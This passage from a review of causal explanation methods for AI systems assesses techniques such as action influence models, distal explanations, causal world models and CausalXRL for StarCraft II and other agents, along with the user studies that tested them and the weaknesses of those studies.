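Players first did the task alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after seeing CAMEL's explanations. The explanations improved both their understanding of the AI and their scores, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them. Players chose better when to use the AI, and some moved their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left. This is the best evidence that CAMEL helped people understand the AI correctly. But Druce and colleagues do not give the number of players or any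 test statistics, and refer readers elsewhere for the full findings. Players also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The study didn't compare causal explanations with other kinds, so it can't show that causality made them useful.

Some players understood a correct explanation but rejected it because a human would never fail in that way. Others explained the AI's behaviour in human terms, such as being "scared of the big enemies". Some attributed goals and tactics to behaviour as simple as attacking the nearest enemy. This partly supports the idea that people accept human-like explanations more readily, even when the true cause is one a person would not cite, such as the odd number of soldiers.

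Druce and colleagues also ran into the problem of causal selection. Either one large change or several small ones could usually have altered the AI's decision, and the surrogate provided no way to choose which to mention. They compare this to flowers that die because neither the gardener nor the Queen of England watered them. People blame only the gardener, although either could have saved the flowers. The team describes automating such choices as an unsolved research problem.

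### Learning factors that change the output

Harradon and colleagues' method requires access to a network's internal layers. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, need only the classifier's output probabilities and their gradients, which show how each probability responds to small changes in the pixels. They train a generator, *g*, to produce realistic images from a few numbers called latent factors. One group of factors, *α*, should affect the classifier's output, *Y*. The other group, *β*, should account for everything else that varies between images. They choose the generator that maximises

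*C*(*α*, *Y*) + *λ* × *D*

*C* measures how much *α* influences the output, *D* measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

*C* is the mutual information between *α* and the classifier's output *Y*, or how much knowing *α* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If a classifier chooses between two equally common classes, the mutual information is 1 bit when *α* determines the choice and 0 when *α* reveals nothing about it. Mutual information ordinarily measures association, but here it also measures causal influence because the method draws every factor independently at random, so no confounder can link *α* to *Y*. Observing a value of *α* is therefore as informative about *Y* as setting it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on this design.

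*D* prevents the generator from changing the output by producing images that could never occur. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compare an explanation based on such images to telling a loan applicant that he would have been approved if he had made a negative number of late payments. The balance between the two parts matters even for a simple classifier that gives a high score only when two separate conditions both hold. When two causal factors are used to explain this classifier and *λ* is small, both factors move the image in nearly the same direction, the one that changes the output most. A larger *λ* makes their directions differ more, so that together they cover the variety in the data.

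To choose how many factors of each type to use, the researchers start with only *β* factors and add more until the images stop improving. They then convert these into *α* factors one at a time, raising *λ* to keep the images realistic, and stop when the influence of the *α* factors levels off.

For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, this procedure gave one *α* factor and seven *β* factors. Changing *α* altered both the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8 and the classifier's answer. Changing the *β* factors altered features such as stroke thickness and slant, but not the answer. For a second classifier, which sorted pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, the procedure used two *α* factors and four *β* factors. Replacing an *α* factor with a random value made this classifier much less accurate, while replacing a *β* factor had almost no effect.

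The classifier itself produces the output for every generated image, so the measured effects are real effects on the classifier. But if the classifier relies on something the generator can't reproduce, such as a faint watermark, none of the factors will reveal it. The images don't need to be labeled in advance, but a person still has to look at how they change and describe the changes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test the explanations on people, and they call for research on how users understand them. They also warn that their method relies on neural networks that are hard to understand.

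### A causal graph from predictions alone

Sani and colleagues need even less access to the classifier. Their method uses only its predictions and a set of images that people have annotated with features, so an auditor could apply it to a company's proprietary model. They use an established algorithm called FCI to infer causes from which features and predictions vary together, without intervening on anything.

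FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if a statistical test finds that the two variables are independent once the values of some others are known. It then uses the pattern of remaining links to work out which way the arrows can point. Sani and colleagues add one assumption, that a prediction cannot cause a feature of the image. A feature can end up with one of three links to the prediction:

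- feature → prediction: the feature is a cause of the prediction.
- feature ↔ prediction: an unmeasured confounder affects both, and the feature is not a cause.
- feature o→ prediction: the feature may be a cause, but the data cannot rule out a confounder.

They first tried the method on artificial images containing bars, circles and rectangles. A simulated person responded to each image with a probability that depended only on vertical bars and circles. By their formula, the probability was about 38% with neither shape, 88% with only a vertical bar, 78% with only a circle, and 98% with both. Rectangles had no effect on the response but appeared more often in images with circles. Sani and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 of these images, and it predicted the responses to new ones with 81% accuracy. They then left circles out of the list of features, to imitate an annotator who overlooks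 something important. The relevant part of the resulting graph was

vertical bar o→ prediction ↔ rectangle

The graph correctly shows that the vertical bar is a possible cause and the rectangle is not. The double-headed arrow also shows that something is missing from the list. A ranking of features by correlation could have made the rectangle look important.

The researchers then sorted photographs of birds into nine groups and used a network that identified the group with 87% accuracy. They combined 312 annotated attributes into 26 and ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data. FCI most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as causes or possible causes of the network's prediction. In a second experiment, with 239 chest X-rays and a pneumonia classifier that was 75% accurate, it most consistently identified collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs, and infiltration (a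 hazy area in the lung).

These results are plausible but hard to verify. The consistency scores count definite and possible causes together, and in the X-ray experiment all three findings switched between the two across resamples. If a hospital examined its sickest patients on a different X-ray machine, and the network had learned to recognise that machine's images, fluid around the lungs could be linked to the prediction without causing it. Sani and colleagues list scanner settings among the annotations they lacked, and say they have no expertise in birds or lungs.

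They suggest checking a graph by editing images realistically, for example by adding fluid to an X-ray, and seeing whether the prediction changes. They describe an informal test of this kind on Google's image-labelling service, which labelled a handheld thermometer "gun" in a photograph of a dark-skinned hand. After someone crudely lightened the skin, the label changed to "monocular".

Sani and colleagues also compared their graphs with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that here highlighted important parts of each image. Both highlighted the bird's body or large areas of the lungs, so they couldn't show whether a wing's shape or its pattern mattered. But only the causal method had access to the annotations, which probably account for much of its advantage. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and didn't test them on users, though they propose doing so.

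### Exact explanations from a network's geometry

In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) derive explanations from a network's own equations. They object to using a simplified copy because it may not reflect how the original makes decisions. Their method applies to networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any input, each neuron is therefore either on or off. All inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons form a region with flat sides, and within that region the network computes a single linear function.

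To answer "why this output?", the method lists the inequalities that define the part of the region where the network gives that output, and removes any redundant ones. The rule in the first loan example has only one region, so the explanation for the refusal would be that salary + 5 × balance was no more than $225,000, which is exact and easy to read. To answer "why not that output?", the method first checks whether the other output is possible in the same region. If it isn't, the method tries switching each neuron alone, then pairs, and so on, until it finds a region where it is, and then reports the inequalities that separate the two regions. The search minimises the number of neurons that switch, which may not give the smallest change in salary or savings.

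The guarantee of fidelity is much stronger than for a fitted surrogate, but the explanations quickly become unreadable. Each inequality can involve every input, and the number of inequalities can grow with the number of neurons. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, each inequality could have up to 784 terms. Answering a "why not" question could require checking 2ⁿ patterns in a network with *n* neurons, although Woods and colleagues expect the search to stop much sooner in practice. They report no experiments on networks or with people, and admit that the explanations are "arguably not very satisfying". The variables are the network's inputs, so an explanation of an image would be about pixels unless someone translated it. The method doesn't yet cover convolutional networks, the type that the other researchers used to classify images.

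## Explaining a StarCraft II agent with a hand-drawn causal graph

The Amidar agent learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. This training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in any situation. A policy stored in a neural network is an opaque model. Unlike the bank's model, which makes one decision per applicant, an agent makes a long series of decisions, and the benefit of an action may come only much later.

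The action influence model of Madumal and colleagues is the main attempt to make such agents explain themselves as people do. It is still a standard reference, and *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) discusses it first among causal methods for sequential decisions.

### A graph whose arrows carry actions

In StarCraft II, players build a base and raise an army to destroy the enemy's. Madumal and colleagues reduced the game to four actions: building a supply depot, building a barracks, training soldiers and attacking. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the nine variables in their model. Three are the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks the agent has, and three are the number, health and location of its soldiers. The others are the enemy's location and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.

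The researchers drew the causal graph by hand. Each arrow is labelled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains soldiers. This kind of graph belongs to an action influence model, which has a separate equation for each action that can change a variable, where an ordinary structural causal model has one equation per variable. Variables with no outgoing arrows stand for the agent's reward, which in this game comes from destroying enemy units and buildings.

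As the agent trains, it records each situation, the action it took and the situation that followed. Regression fits each equation to the steps in which the agent took the relevant action, so a step in which it built a depot updates only the equation that predicts depots from workers. People therefore choose the direction of each arrow, and regression estimates its strength. Madumal and colleagues argue that the directions are much easier to write down than a full model of the game, and that they can be tested against data.

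### Answering "why?" and "why not?"

If a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot, the system follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. To avoid overwhelming people with long chains, Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation, which names only the variable that the action changes directly, the variables immediately before the reward, and the reward variables.

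They keep the end of the chain because the psychologists McClure and Hilton found that people treat the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. In the depot example, the chain is so short that the rule removes nothing. The rule is a crude form of causal selection because in a longer chain it would keep or drop causes based on their position in the graph, while people in the urn experiments chose causes based on what was likely and what actually happened.

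A "why not?" question requires two chains. In the paper's example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a depot, and the viewer asks why it didn't build a barracks. The system answers in four steps:

1. It finds the chain for the actual action, which runs from depots to soldiers to destroyed units and buildings.
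2. It finds the chain for the alternative, which runs from barracks to soldiers to destroyed units and buildings.
3. It estimates the conditions in which building a barracks would have been the best choice. These are the same as the actual ones, except that the agent has 3 depots.
4. It reports what differs between the two cases, which is 1 depot against 3, and adds the goal.

The resulting explanation is that building a depot was more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. It omits the most informative number, the three depots at which a barracks would have become the better choice. It is also unclear where that number comes from. Under the paper's formal definition, only the values that the alternative action would change are recalculated. Building a barracks doesn't change the number of depots, so that number should stay at 1,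 but the example uses what Madumal and colleagues call the "optimal" value.

A person might answer differently. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes a later study in which McClure and Hilton found that the missing condition matters more when something has prevented an action. If Fred wanted a coffee and didn't get one, people readily mention that he was short of money. If a shortage of depots held the agent back, a person would probably just say that it didn't have enough yet.

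### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues measured fidelity by how often the model correctly predicted the agent's next action. For each equation, they compared the variable's current value with the value the equation predicted, and chose the action with the largest difference. They reasoned that an agent trying to play optimally would take the action with the biggest effect.

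In StarCraft II, the predictions were right 91% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of regression. In four simpler tasks, accuracy ranged from 58% to 86%. It was only about 57% in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged figure learns to walk, because the method can't accurately represent continuous movements. Madumal and colleagues don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the agent's most frequent action, so the StarCraft II figure is hard to judge.

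The prediction method also assumes that the agent plays well. The Amidar agent, which had memorised its moves, would often have broken this assumption. An action influence model describes how actions change the game. Its explanations therefore show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it, as the follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges.

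### The study of 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them equally between four conditions:

- **No explanation:** participants only watched the agent play.
- **Relevant variables:** they also received sentences of the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P", with a diagram of situations and actions. This method came from earlier work by Khan, Poupart and Black.
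- **Causal:** they received explanations from the action influence model, with the relevant part of the causal graph.
- **Detailed causal:** they received the same kind of explanation from a graph that split the actions into smaller ones.

Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken a particular action. For the prediction test, they watched eight new clips and chose what the agent would do next. Four clips showed situations similar to ones they had seen explained, and the other four required them to combine what they had learned from different clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1 and a wrong prediction scored 0.

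The average scores out of 16 were 10.90 with causal explanations, 10.20 with detailed causal explanations, 8.97 with relevant variables and 8.53 with no explanation. The table compares each pair of groups, using a test that corrects for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | Difference in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Causal and no explanation | 2.40 | 0.006 |
| Causal and relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.034 |
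| Detailed causal and no explanation | 1.67 | 0.097 |
| Detailed causal and relevant variables | 1.23 | 0.316 |
| Causal and detailed causal | 0.73 | 0.735 |
| Relevant variables and no explanation | 0.43 | 0.930 |

The lowest average looks worse than it was because someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. Participants rarely gave that answer, and scoring it as 0 hardly changed the averages. People given causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.5 for those shown relevant variables and 4.2 for those given no explanation, so the benefit was about one extra correct prediction.

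Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. Causal explanations scored significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations, by 0.7 to 1.0 points, for being complete, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Compared with no explanation, they scored significantly higher only for sufficient detail. When participants rated how well they understood, the causal group scored 0.33 points above the group with no explanation and 0.40 above the relevant-variable group, but neither difference was significant.

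Trust did not rise significantly on any of the four scales, on which participants rated their confidence in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe it seemed. The paper's abstract reports that causal explanations did better on "these measures", which include trust, but its introduction and results report that the effect on trust was not significant. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy player. CAMEL's pedestrian study had the opposite result, with higher trust but no better predictions.

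### Causality was not the only difference

The experiment can't show that causality improved the predictions. The rival explanations were a weak comparison because they helped no more than having no explanation. They were also partly causal, since saying that an action is likely to increase a variable describes an effect. The causal explanations also traced effects to the agent's goal, could contrast the action with an alternative, and came with a different kind of diagram. Any of these features could have improved the predictions. A group given only "it is building depots so that it can destroy the enemy" would have shown how much the goal contributed by itself.

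The detailed causal explanations shared most of these features but did not lead to significantly better predictions than either rival explanation. The predictions were also not significantly worse than with the simpler causal explanations, so the study can't show whether the extra detail made predictions worse. In the causal group, people who asked more questions did not score significantly higher, although a group of 30 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

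Participants may also have learned more about the game than about the agent. Someone who understands that soldiers require barracks can predict many moves by any competent player. CAMEL's StarCraft II study addressed this by deliberately giving the AI faults. A soldier that doesn't attack when the player has an odd number of soldiers would be hard to explain with an action influence model, because the model describes what attacks achieve, not when the agent attacks.

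Predicting the next action is a limited test. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cite this study as an example of its use and say the test is easy to check and works in many settings. But they warn that people can sometimes guess the answer, and that knowing the next of several thousand actions may reveal little about an agent's overall plan. The test also rules out any explanation that mentions the next action, even when that would help. They still prefer it to ratings alone.

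### How people explained the agent

The study of 120 people did not compare the system's explanations with ones that people wrote, so it could not show whether the two were similar. The follow-up began by collecting human explanations. Thirty people watched StarCraft II agents, ten with no explanation, ten with relevant-variable explanations and ten with causal explanations. For each of eight new situations, they then predicted the agent's next action and wrote an explanation, giving 240 in total.

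The researchers labelled the ideas in each written response. People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the situation, such as the number of barracks. The third most common idea was time, usually a later action that the current one would make possible. One person wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". People mentioned causes even when they had seen no causal explanations.

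This pattern fits what Hilton and colleagues call an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second, which causes a third. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of installing a light switch, which enables someone to press it, which causes the light to turn on. In StarCraft II, building a barracks similarly makes it possible to train soldiers. The follow-up calls the later action "distal", meaning distant, although psychologists normally use the word for causes far back in the past rather than actions still to come.

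The procedure may have exaggerated how often people mention the future when explaining an action. Participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted what the agent would do next, so some were probably justifying their prediction. One wrote that the army was in good health and would "most likely continue to attack". Two-thirds of the participants had also seen a system's explanations first, which could have influenced their own.

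### Building later actions into the explanation

The distal explanation model combines three parts. A decision tree imitates the agent's policy, choosing an action through a short series of tests on the situation. The hand-drawn causal graph filters out any variables in the tree that are not on the action's causal chain. A recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, uses the agent's recent situations and actions to predict the later action that the current one will enable.

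Because the decision tree models the agent's choices and not just the game, its explanations describe the rule that the agent appears to follow rather than what the army needs. In one example, the agent has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot, and the viewer again asks why it didn't build a barracks. The tree chooses a depot when there are more than 2 barracks. The system lowers the number to 1.99, just below this threshold, and finds that the tree now chooses a barracks, so the explanation contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99. The earlier model answered the same question, in a different situation, by citing a shortage of depots.

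The tree also predicted the agent's actions more accurately in all six tasks, as the table shows. For the causal equations, the table lists the best result from the three types of regression.

| Task | Causal equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
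| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

These trees had no more end points than the agent had actions, which kept them small enough to read. They were trained on pairs of situations and actions, without the causal graph, so the improvement in fidelity came from imitating the agent directly. The graph was used to select which of the tree's reasons to mention and to connect them to a goal.

For a question about training soldiers, the earlier causal explanation is that the agent aims to have more soldiers so that it can destroy more of the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 soldiers, and that training more will enable it to attack later.

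### The study of 90 people

The researchers tested the new model in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In the first, the agent fought an enemy, and in the second, it rescued a missing unit. In the third, the agent and the participant each controlled part of the map and had to construct a series of buildings together. The 90 participants each saw video clips from all three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Each combination of scenario and condition had 30 people, who answered four questions each. The table gives the proportion of correct answers.

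| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario. They were significantly better than causal explanations only when people built together with the agent (p < 0.001). The difference was not significant for fighting (p = 0.297) or rescue (p = 0.095).

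The results only partly support the earlier finding that causal explanations help. Causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in the fighting scenario (p = 0.019), but not in the other two. That result depends on treating all 120 answers as independent, although each person gave four. The researchers also ran a t-test, which gave p = 0.056.

The large improvement in the building scenario may have come from explanations that were close to instructions, rather than from a better understanding of the agent. In the other scenarios, participants predicted what the agent would do next, but in this one they said what they would do next themselves. Each building made later ones possible, so an explanation could name the next step in the chain. Such explanations are useful for teamwork, but following them is different from being able to predict an unfamiliar system.

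Ratings followed a similar pattern. In the building scenario, distal explanations received the maximum rating of 5 about 40% of the time on each of four scales, compared with about 20% for causal explanations. In the fighting scenario, the difference was significant only on the scale for sufficient detail, and in the rescue scenario it was not significant on any scale. The researchers suggest that people may rate an explanation more highly when they feel they understand the agent better.

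The study had no group that saw only the decision tree's thresholds or only the predicted later action, so it can't show whether the causal graph, the thresholds or the later action made the difference. A different experiment suggests that information about the future can help without a causal graph. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with one of four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify each agent's goal from an explanation, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

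People were right 53.0% of the time after watching a video of what the agent did next in a similar situation during training. Their accuracy was 34.9% with a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, 28.7% when told only the agent's next action, and 22.5% when shown which parts of the screen influenced that action. Yet people rated the reward forecast as the hardest to understand and the next-action explanation almost as highly as the video. Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from ratings whether an explanation works.

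### The cost of drawing the graph

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies the hand-drawn graph as the main shortcoming of both models, and their creators also call it a weakness. They were able to check a nine-variable graph against data, but they acknowledge that drawing one may be impractical for larger problems. People also chose the variables and arrows and wrote the sentence templates, so some of the resemblance to human explanations was built in before the system learned anything. Newer methods such as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learn the arrows from the agent's experience. *CausalXRL* (2026) tests causal explanations by asking people to predict an agent's strategy.

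## Learning the causal graph from an agent's behaviour

People who draw a causal graph for an agent rely on what they know about the game, so the graph may describe their beliefs rather than the agent. Watching the agent play may not expose the mistake. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to collect a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. During agent A's training, the pill was always on one side when the floor was grass and on the other when it was sand. Agent B trained on every combination of floor type and pill location.

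In mazes where the floor and the pill still matched, the agents behaved almost identically. When the pill was on the left, both went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. Agent B still went left with a probability of 0.996 when the pill was there, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because A had been following the floor. An expert who drew an arrow from the pill to the agent's choice would have been right only about B.

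Causal discovery methods infer the graph's arrows from data, as FCI did for the bird classifier. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* (Zhu, Tay and Zhang, 2026) lists the assumptions these methods usually need. The data must include every relevant variable, so that no unobserved confounder remains, and two causes must not happen to cancel each other out. Most methods also assume that causes never run in a loop, although those for data recorded over time can relax this.

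### A model of the game learned from play

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, by Yu, Ruan and Xing, uses causal discovery to produce the kind of explanation that action influence models give. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. In one test environment, a StarCraft II mini-game, the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as it can. Yu and colleagues reduced the game's hundreds of variables to six: the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the money available, and the time. The agent acts by choosing what to build next, if anything.

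The method draws an arrow from a current variable to a variable at the next step if the two are still related once all the other current variables, including the action, are known. This condition matters because the agent's habits create correlations. For example, if the agent builds barracks whenever it has many workers, a large number of workers will tend to precede an increase in barracks, even though only the order to build affects the barracks. Taking the action into account removes the correlation. Since every arrow runs forward in time, the graph can't contain a loop.

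Neural networks then learn the equations. For each predicted variable, they give every cause *i* an attention weight, which determines its share in the prediction:

weight of *i* = exp(*k*ᵢ · *q*) / (1 + Σ exp(*k* · *q*))

Here, *q* is a list of numbers computed from the action, *k*ᵢ is a learned list for cause *i*, and the sum covers every current variable that is a cause, except the action. The 1 accounts for the action's own share. Because *q* depends on the action, a cause can have a large weight when the agent builds marines and almost none when it builds depots. Dropping the causes with small weights leaves a separate, smaller graph for each action.

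To explain an action, the system simulates the next few steps with the learned equations and the agent's policy, and keeps the paths that lead from the present to a reward. In one example, the agent builds supply depots, raising their number from 7 to 11. The number of barracks then rises from 1 to 3 and then to 6, and after four steps the number of marines has risen from none to 6. The short version of this explanation mentions the depots and the 6 marines but leaves out the barracks, although people explaining StarCraft agents often mentioned the later action that the current one makes possible.

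Yu and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with a known causal graph and misleading correlations. It identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for attention weights without causal discovery. In the StarCraft game, the explanations from attention alone included the claim that the number of depots grows naturally with time. Yu and colleagues did not test any of the explanations on people.

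They also used the model to train agents on simulated experience, and these agents learned roughly as well as agents trained with ordinary world models that have no causal graph. They argue that explaining an agent with the model it trained on makes the explanations more faithful to its intentions. But the agent's policy is still a separate neural network. The causal model takes the agent's action as an input and has no equation for how the agent chooses it.

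Yu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the true arrows are the same whatever policy the agent follows. With unlimited and sufficiently varied data, the graph would describe only the game. With limited data, the agent's experience affects what the method can find. The StarCraft graph had no arrow from workers to money, though every human player knows that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not tried building workers often enough to reveal the connection. The missing arrow may also have affected the agent, because the agent learned from games simulated by a model without that arrow.

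A hand-drawn graph would have included that arrow and hidden a fact about the agent's experience. But a missing arrow is hard to interpret on its own. When a simulated moon lander's graph showed no causes for coming to rest, Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that resting was not important to the policy. It could equally mean that the lander rarely came to rest in the data.

In *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026) learn a structural causal model of a simulated mobile phone network and use its causal chains to explain an agent that controls the network.

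### How CausalXRL builds its graphs

Attaching arrows to actions becomes less useful when an agent commands many units at once. If soldiers are destroying the enemy's base, an arrow from soldiers to the base adds little to what a viewer can already see. *CausalXRL*, by Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, therefore looks for causal links between broader features of the game, such as the number of units of each type on each side.

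Their main example is MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game on a 16 by 16 grid. Workers gather resources, bases produce workers, and barracks produce three kinds of soldier, called Light, Heavy and Ranged. The agent plays blue against a red opponent, a program that won the 2020 MicroRTS competition. The method has five steps:

1. Experts choose the features. The paper proposes that they first make suggestions independently, then argue over disputed ones while looking at the same replay, and finally vote, with votes weighted by confidence.
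2. The system replays the agent's games and records the features whenever any of them changes.
3. For each ordered pair of features, it fits a model that predicts the change in the second feature from the first and all the others. The model, called BART, adds together many small decision trees and estimates its own uncertainty.
4. It uses that model to estimate the effect of the first feature on the second, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero. These arrows form the global graph.
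5. For a single game state, it repeats the comparison with that state's values and labels each arrow with its average effect. This produces a local graph.

If *f* is the fitted model, the effect in step 4 is

effect = *f*(first feature high, others) − *f*(first feature average, others)

By default, "high" means one standard deviation above the average. The other features keep the same values in both predictions, so the difference should reflect the first feature alone. The models also include elapsed game time, because features that all tend to grow during a game could otherwise appear to cause each other.

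One local graph covers a moment when blue was building a barracks and red was producing a Heavy unit. It has a positive arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units and a negative arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavy units. Zhang and colleagues interpret this chain as the agent's strategy for weakening red. In the steps that followed, a Ranged unit from the new barracks did eliminate a red Heavy unit.

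### Why the cost grows with the square of the number of features

A graph with *n* features has *n* × (*n* − 1) ordered pairs, and the method fits one model for each. That makes 182 models for 14 features and 756 for 28, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the work. Standard discovery algorithms may test the same pair many times, each time controlling for a different combination of neighbouring features. In the worst case, the computation they need grows as *n* to the power *k* + 2, where *k* is the largest number of neighbours any feature has.

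On a version of MicroRTS with 14 features, CausalXRL built its global graph in 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 for FCI and 20.9 for a related algorithm, PC. The comparison did not include the closest earlier method, the causal world model of Yu and colleagues, and the worst-case formula doesn't fit their rule, which also tests each pair only once. The speed advantage over their method is therefore unproven. Counting models also ignores how long each one takes to fit, which can grow with the number of features.

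### Predicting the agent's actions

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action to the graph as another variable. They predicted the action from the features whose arrows point to it, giving more weight to stronger arrows. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of a linear model and a decision tree, which could use every feature.

| Task | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
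|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The decision tree did better in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and CausalXRL did better in the other three tasks. CausalXRL's advantage in those tasks may come from its use of many trees rather than from the causal graph. It combined several BART models, each made of many trees, and a group of trees often predicts better than a single tree. A comparison with a BART model given all the features and no graph would have been more informative.

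The test also left out every situation where the local graph had no arrow into the action, and the paper does not give their number. Finally, the graphs tested used the games' original variables plus the action, while the graphs shown to people in MicroRTS linked counts of units. The 86.0% figure therefore doesn't measure the fidelity of the explanations that people saw.

### The study of eight experts

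Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people through a graduate student email list. Each had played real-time strategy games for more than seven years. The experts watched a clip of the agent playing, wrote down the causal links they noticed, and then compared their links with the global graph. The paper does not report how many of the links matched, so the comparison does not directly show how closely a learned graph resembles the causes people cite.

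Every expert then took a prediction test under two conditions, with different questions in each. In one condition they saw the local graph for a game state. In the control condition they saw SHAP feature weights and could look back at earlier states. They got 8 of 8 predictions right with the local graph and 4 of 8 in the control condition.

The totals suggest that each expert answered one question per condition. If so, only four people did better with the graph, and a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons.

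People in the control condition could also look back at earlier states, but experts with the local graph could not. Looking back may have helped or distracted the control group, and the study can't separate this effect from that of the SHAP scores.

The questions favoured the graph. One asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if red built more Heavy units. Another asked how the agent would respond to red's Heavy units, with options such as building a barracks and then more Ranged units. Someone could answer either by reading the graph, without learning anything that would help with a new state. But the correct answers came from what happened next in the game, so the result is some evidence that those local graphs were accurate.

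On five-point scales, the experts gave the local graphs 4.63 for helping them understand the agents, 4.50 for being satisfying and 4.38 for containing enough information. The global graph scored 4.50, 4.00 and 3.75. Average ratings for trust in the local graphs ranged from 4.00 to 4.75. The paper gives no ratings for the SHAP condition, so it can't show that people prefer causal graphs, though one expert said the directed links made them more confident than SHAP did in predicting the agent's next moves.

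### Feedback loops

One local graph had a negative arrow from blue Ranged units to blue Heavy units and another from Heavy back to Ranged. One expert, E5, found this confusing until the experimenter explained it. The two types compete for the same resources, so having more of one tends to slow the growth of the other. E5 said users had to compare the sizes of the two effects, −0.88 and −0.55, to see that the loop was "a tradeoff rather than a contradiction".

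Other research suggests that many people would have the same difficulty. *Thinking in Terms of Change over Time* (Eidin, Bielik and colleagues, 2023) studied tenth-grade students who built computer models of chemical reactions. The students learned to explain change over time, but left feedback out of their models and explanations. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* (Davis, Bramley and Rehder, 2020) asked adults to work out how sliders on a screen affected each other, sometimes in loops. The adults learned a good deal, but their errors suggested they judged one pair of sliders at a time rather than the whole system.

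A graph with loops may therefore be accurate but unlike the explanation a person would give. Drawing the same units at successive moments, as in Yu and colleagues' chains, would turn the loop into a sequence that is easier to follow. It could also replace the pair of arrows with the reason for them, which is that resources spent on a Ranged unit are unavailable for a Heavy one.

This loop also depended on the threshold for drawing an arrow. Both of its arrows disappeared from the global graph when Zhang and colleagues used a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. Moving from 90% to 95% had already removed the arrow from red barracks to red Heavy units and the one from blue bases to blue workers, even though barracks produce Heavy units and bases produce workers. A missing arrow, like the one from workers to money, therefore doesn't show that one thing has no effect on another.

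### When a confounder is missing

CausalXRL assumes that its features include every confounder. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that the data contain all relevant state variables. But experts choose the features, and counts of units leave out their positions and health. Including elapsed time deals with only one possible confounder.

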